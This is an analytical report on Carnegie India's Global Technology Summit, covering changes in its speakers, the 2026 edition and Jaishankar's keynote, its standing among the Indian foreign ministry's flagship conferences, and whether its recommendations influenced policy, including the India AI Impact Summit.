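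The kind of business speaker also changed. Many of the business speakers on Carnegie India's 2017 agenda had founded or ran small firms, in fields such as online lending, electric vehicles and biotechnology. In 2025, sixteen of the thirty business speakers worked for the summit's corporate partners, and every partner except Qualcomm had at least one speaker. Eleven of the sixteen had jobs in law, public policy or corporate affairs. Companies employ these staff to deal with governments, so it is natural for them to speak at a policy conference, but this leaves less room for people who build the technology.

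Seven people appear in both the 2017 and 2025 agendas, and some had changed jobs. Sunil Abraham spoke for a civil society group in 2017 and was at Meta by 2025. So was Rob Sherman, the Facebook privacy officer on the same 2017 panel. Nivruti Rai had moved from Intel to Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency.

Several groups were scarce in 2025:

- University researchers. At least five of the 2017 speakers worked at universities or teaching institutes. In 2025 the only clear case was Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at the Mercatus Center, which is part of George Mason University. The growth in the research group came from think tanks and nonprofits, and ten of its 32 people belonged to Carnegie's own centres.
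- State governments. Ministers from Karnataka had spoken in 2017 and 2019, when the summit was in their capital. Nobody represented a state government in 2025.
- Journalists. The editor Shekhar Gupta chaired two sessions in 2019, but Carnegie India listed no working journalist as a speaker or moderator in 2025.
- People from Chinese institutions. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Beijing investment company, had addressed the 2019 summit by video. In 2025 a whole panel discussed the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without anyone from China.

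Women were better represented than before. Judging by names, they were about one in ten speakers in 2017 and three in ten in 2025.

These counts cover only the public stage. Carnegie India does not publish guest lists for the closed-door sessions, where the balance may be different.

### The 2026 programme and Jaishankar's speech

On 1 December 2026, the day before the tenth summit opened, IANS reported that the government expected ten closed-door sessions, more than 25 public discussions, and over 350 speakers and participants from more than 20 countries. No final count had appeared by 5 December, the day after the summit ended.

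If the forecasts were right, the public programme was about the same size as in 2025 and the private one was slightly larger. The 350 figure cannot be the whole audience, since some 2,000 people attended in 2025. It probably corresponds to that year's 98 speakers and roughly 180 closed-door participants. The organisers sorted the discussions into four tracks, and Carnegie India advised visitors to follow the issues closest to their work.

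Jaishankar gave the opening keynote on 3 December, the second day, so the first day was probably private again. According to Open Magazine, he said there was now no "Alamogordo moment" or "Sputnik moment", referring to the first atomic bomb test and the first satellite. He said the wars in Ukraine, the Gulf and the Red Sea suggested that a new military capability now quickly produces another to counter it. He described an "unstable equilibrium", unstable "because technology is so dynamic" and an equilibrium because he expected it to become the normal state of affairs.

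He drew a lesson for diplomacy from the Quad, the grouping of India, the United States, Japan and Australia. He said that the group began about a decade ago with a very different agenda and that technology is now at the centre of its work (Dainik Jagran, 2026, in a Hindi report from the Press Trust of India). He wanted governments to identify the technologies that add most to national power, and he said that India was ready for the new conditions. He advised Indians to make use of their country's diversity and talent (Hindustan Times, *Indians must leverage diversity and talent to stay ahead in global technology*, 2026).

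### The Innovation Dialogue

The smaller companion event was first held in Bengaluru on 8 and 9 October 2024 and was mostly private. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024), more than 170 people from nineteen countries took part in workshops and roundtables on AI, DPI and technology partnerships, followed by a few public sessions at the end. A similar number, about 180, attended the closed-door sessions of the full summit six months later, so the dialogue was roughly the private part of a summit without the large audience.

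Carnegie India wanted to hold the dialogue outside Delhi to reach places where people work on technology, and to go further into the technical side of policy questions. It invited companies' engineers as well as their policy staff, along with start-ups, venture capitalists and legal researchers. Many such people had stopped coming to the main summit since 2017, and the dialogue brought some of them back, in the city where the summit began. Carnegie India held the second dialogue in New Delhi in December 2025.

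## The summit's place among India's foreign policy conferences

India's foreign ministry treats the Global Technology Summit as one of four "flagship" conferences that present Indian foreign policy to the world, and the only one devoted to technology. Governments do not negotiate there. Three of the changes participants asked for in 2025 came about, two within months and the third soon after, but in each case other people were also pressing for it or the Indian government had already promised it.

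### What "flagship" means

In evidence to the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs, the ministry named the Raisina Dialogue, the Global Technology Summit, the Asia Economic Dialogue and the Indian Ocean Conference as "four flagship annual conferences". It does not define "flagship", but Indian think tanks organise all four, and all four attract foreign officials. The ministry also supports smaller events around the country, such as the NADI Dialogue in Guwahati, without calling them flagships. In official usage, a flagship conference is therefore one of the few recurring international conferences that the ministry backs, through a think tank, to present India's views to a foreign audience.

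The summit has had this status since at least November 2020, when the Embassy of India, Budapest listed it among "the four flagship MEA annual conferences". The embassy's list has a "Geo-economic Dialogue" where later lists have the Asia Economic Dialogue. In December 2024 an opposition member of Parliament asked about "global flagship platforms like the Raisina Dialogue". The Ministry of External Affairs named the same four conferences as in its evidence to the committee, but called them "major foreign policy outreach initiatives and conferences" rather than flagships. Elsewhere in that evidence, the ministry mentions four flagship conferences but lists five, adding the India-US Forum.

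Carnegie India calls the summit its "annual flagship event", meaning only that it is the think tank's main conference. Asian News International's *Global technology summit 2022* (2022) calls it "India's annual flagship event on Geotechnology", and the official statement that IANS reported in December 2026 uses nearly the same description. The ministry lists the summit as one of its four main conferences, but that does not make it the country's leading one on technology.

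### The four conferences compared

The ministry gives each conference its own field, as the table shows.

| Conference | Think tank | Field | First held | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisina Dialogue | Observer Research Foundation (ORF) | Geopolitics | 2016 | New Delhi |
| Indian Ocean Conference | India Foundation | Geostrategy | 2016 | Moves between countries |
| Global Technology Summit | Carnegie India | Geotechnology | 2016 | Bengaluru, then New Delhi |
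| Asia Economic Dialogue | Pune International Centre | Geoeconomics | 2023 or earlier | Pune |

Vinay Kwatra, then foreign secretary, told the committee that the Raisina Dialogue began in 2015, but ORF held the first one in March 2016. Three of the four conferences therefore started within the same year.

The Raisina Dialogue has since become by far the grandest of these conferences. Kwatra recalled that about 100 people attended when it began. In March 2023, Italy's prime minister attended, along with at least 30 foreign ministers and delegations from more than 100 countries. The technology summit drew a large audience in 2025, but no visiting foreign minister appeared on its public stage. The ministry's evidence does not include attendance figures for the other two conferences.

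The technology summit's advantage is the time it can give to one field. Kwatra estimated that the Raisina Dialogue covered 40 to 50 subjects in 48 hours. The 2025 technology summit held a whole panel on the rules for satellites and space debris, and a conversation about Brazil's rural land registry. Carnegie India explains that Brazil built the registry to monitor forests on private land, and that exporters now also use it to prove to the European Union that their goods did not come from deforested land. A general foreign policy conference would probably not spend long on such a system.

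The conferences' subjects sometimes overlap. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists two sessions that ORF held with the foreign ministry in October 2025, one on large language models and the other on dual-use technologies. Both were part of a Raisina event for diplomats.

### How the summit differs from the India AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India hosted a different kind of technology summit, the India AI Impact Summit, which was the fourth in a series of international AI summits after those in Britain, South Korea and France. India's electronics and information technology ministry played "a leading role in organizing" it, according to *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Seven working groups, each with an Indian chair and foreign co-chairs,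 prepared for the summit.

The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* reports that 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the AI summit's closing declaration. Companies announced more than US$250 billion of investment. By 9 March the government had spent 65 crore rupees (650 million) on the event, over a hundred times the foreign ministry's contribution to the 2018 technology summit.

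When a government endorses a declaration, other governments and the public can cite the text later, even though it is not binding like a treaty. The Global Technology Summit produces no such text. After the 2025 edition, Carnegie India published a list of recommendations that "emerged from the discussions", and no government signed it. Such recommendations carry less weight than a negotiated text. They may also get less scrutiny. The 2025 list puts its advice on DeepSeek under the cybersecurity heading and some of its cybersecurity advice under the DeepSeek heading, a mistake that diplomats checking a negotiated text would probably have caught.

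### How Carnegie India's events fed into the AI summit

The two summits were connected from April 2025. On 10 April, ten months before the AI summit, Carnegie India held a closed-door session called "India's AI Summit: From Action to Impact". Participants wanted the government to include small businesses, smaller cities and developing countries, and to keep up the commitments made at earlier AI summits. They also suggested discussing how export controls affect access to technology.

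Two days later S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, gave a public keynote on the plans. He said the earlier summits had moved from worries about safety towards practical benefits, and that India's summit should address the cost of AI and shortages of computing power and skills. He then joined a panel with Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, whose government had just hosted the previous summit. Verdier argued that AI had to serve "existential needs" such as health, agriculture and education.

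The Innovation Dialogue of December 2025 was an official pre-summit event, which brought the two summits closer still. Closed-door sessions began on 10 December, and the public sessions took place on the 11th, the date Carnegie India gives for the event. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* (2025) records more than 200 participants in the closed-door sessions and over 1,200 in the public sessions, online and in person. Aparna Ray, head of the foreign ministry's policy planning division, made the opening remarks. An official from the government's AI programme then explained the summit's priorities by video.

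Most of the dialogue was about why useful AI tools don't get beyond small trials. Separate groups discussed health care, farming and schools, and several speakers blamed government purchasing rules and budgets more than the technology. One session examined the cost of using AI in Indian languages. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens may have only 6,000 to 10,000 for languages like Hindi or Marathi. It therefore splits Hindi text into more tokens than the same text in English, so each request costs more.

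Carnegie India hoped that some of these idewould reach the working groups' "zero drafts", the first versions of their texts. It could raise them directly with Debjani Ghosh and Saurabh Garg, who led two of the seven groups and spoke at the dialogue, both in private and in public. But Ghosh and Garg also brought proposals, including a shared library of successful projects and a charter on spreading access to AI. Carnegie India does not record which ideas came from the participants and which came from the officials.

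Many other organisations had a similar chance to contribute. Yadav and colleagues count 22 pre-summit events that ORF held between August 2025 and January 2026, in cities from Cairo to Menlo Park, and Carnegie India was a partner in two of them. *Event Recap* (Omaar and Kertai, 2026) describes an official pre-summit event in Washington that two other think tanks ran with sponsorship from Google. The Indian organisers consulted more than 500 organisations, so any one meeting probably had a small effect.

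### What became of three requests from 2025

The chip export limits that participants wanted loosened came from the US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and applied to most countries. On 13 May, about a month after the summit, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The American officials at the Track 1.5 dialogue would have heard the request. But Nvidia and Microsoft had publicly attacked the rule before the summit, dozens of other countries also faced caps, and a new administration was reviewing its predecessor's policies. Any of these is a more likely cause of the department's decision than a meeting in Delhi. The department also went further than the participants, who wanted a revised rule that kept its security aims.

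In December 2025, after the rule had ended, participants in the Innovation Dialogue were still warning that AI cooperation between the two countries could stall without approval from senior politicians.

India's 2010 nuclear liability law allowed nuclear plant operators, in some circumstances, to seek compensation from their suppliers after an accident. Foreign suppliers disliked this, and the summit's participants wanted it changed. In December 2025, India's Parliament replaced the 2010 law with a new nuclear energy law that also opened the industry to private companies.

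However, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman had already promised to amend the liability law in her budget speech of February 2025, two months before the summit. Jaishankar, who agreed with the participants, linked the change to India's target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047. The participants might have affected the details of the reform, but suppliers had been making the same complaint for well over a decade.

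The third request was that India present AI as a tool for development, with practical results in health, farming and education. This is close to what happened. The organisers chose the motto "People, Planet, Progress" for the AI summit and set up working groups on economic growth, social inclusion and wider access to AI.

Carnegie India's claim to influence is strongest here, because it held its session early and the AI summit's organisers were taking part in its events. The session's title contained the word "impact", which became part of the AI summit's name. But the title could just as easily have come from officials, who were already planning the summit. India had been presenting itself as a voice for developing countries since at least January 2023, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a summit for 125 of them. The IT ministry was also running its own campaign. Press Information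 Bureau's *India Must Harness AI as a Force for Social Good* (2025) announces a ministry session on "AI for Social Impact" at a science conference that November. ORF's meetings reached similar conclusions about the needs of poorer countries.

In all three cases the policy changed after the summit, but this is weak evidence that the summit caused the change. Organisers of a policy conference naturally choose subjects on which governments are about to act, so governments would have met some of their requests anyway. The 2025 list also recommended an AI safety institute, which the Indian government had already announced that January.

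### Whether such conferences affect policy

When the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs asked how think tanks' work had helped the ministry make policy, Kwatra said he had no "statistical evidence" that a particular product had led to a particular outcome. But he said events such as the Global Technology Summit helped to "shape India's narrative" abroad. He thought their value was impossible to measure, and described it as zero in one way and "incomparable" in another.

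Much of the official evidence suggests that the conferences are mainly for display. The ministry lists them under "narrative building", one of its policy planning division's three tasks. When the committee asked why the division had taken on this work in 2015, the ministry gave seven aims, only one of which was to receive new ideas from outside. The others were mostly about visibility, prestige and access to foreign guests. Kwatra also named the technology summit among the conferences where the division works with organisers "to ensure that our point of view" comes across. This is the clearest official statement that the ministry tries to influence what audiences hear at the summit, though he gave no example of a session that officials had changed. He added that conference organisers sometimes ask the ministry about themes and sometimes accept its suggestions.

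This affects how much weight the ministry's praise for the results deserves. The ministry told Parliament in 2024 that some of the conferences were now "among the leading global conferences on international affairs", without saying which ones or how it judged them. Kwatra's evidence of success was largely the number and rank of the guests. That evidence shows that the Raisina Dialogue attracts attention, but not whether it changes guests' opinions.

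A good suggestion made at the summit does have some chance of reaching an official who was not there. The ministry's policy planning division summarises think tank discussions in a regular compendium, which it sends around the ministry, to Indian embassies and to the heads of think tanks. The ministry told the committee that ideas often begin in unofficial meetings, move to meetings that mix officials and non-officials, and end up as government policy. Kwatra said he had found it "remarkably useful" to hear how academics at the Raisina Dialogue saw world affairs.

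Even speeches that only repeat government policy can help people outside the government learn of it early. Asian News International reported that Jaishankar told the 2022 technology summit that India could not be "agnostic" about technology and had to consider who its partners were and where its data was stored. His speech gave foreign companies good reason to expect that India would judge suppliers on political grounds as well as on price. Krishnan's keynote in April 2025 gave companies and foreign diplomats ten months' notice of what India wanted from the AI summit.

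Contacts are harder to assess, because their benefits may come years later and in private. The ministry values the chance for Indian politicians to meet foreign visitors informally at these events. A start-up founder or an official from a small country may find it hard to arrange a conversation with Krishnan or Ghosh any other way. These meetings would be worth something to the people involved even if the summit changed no policy and nobody read its recommendations.

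One complaint from the Innovation Dialogue could be a better test of influence than the three requests from April, because it was a specific criticism of an existing government scheme. The government's AI programme rents computing power for start-ups and researchers through competitive bidding, which had pushed the price down to 65 rupees an hour for each AI chip. Participants warned that such low prices, together with one-year contracts, could drive the providers out of business. If the IT ministry lengthened the contracts and its officials credited the discussion, that would be much stronger evidence that these meetings can change a decision.
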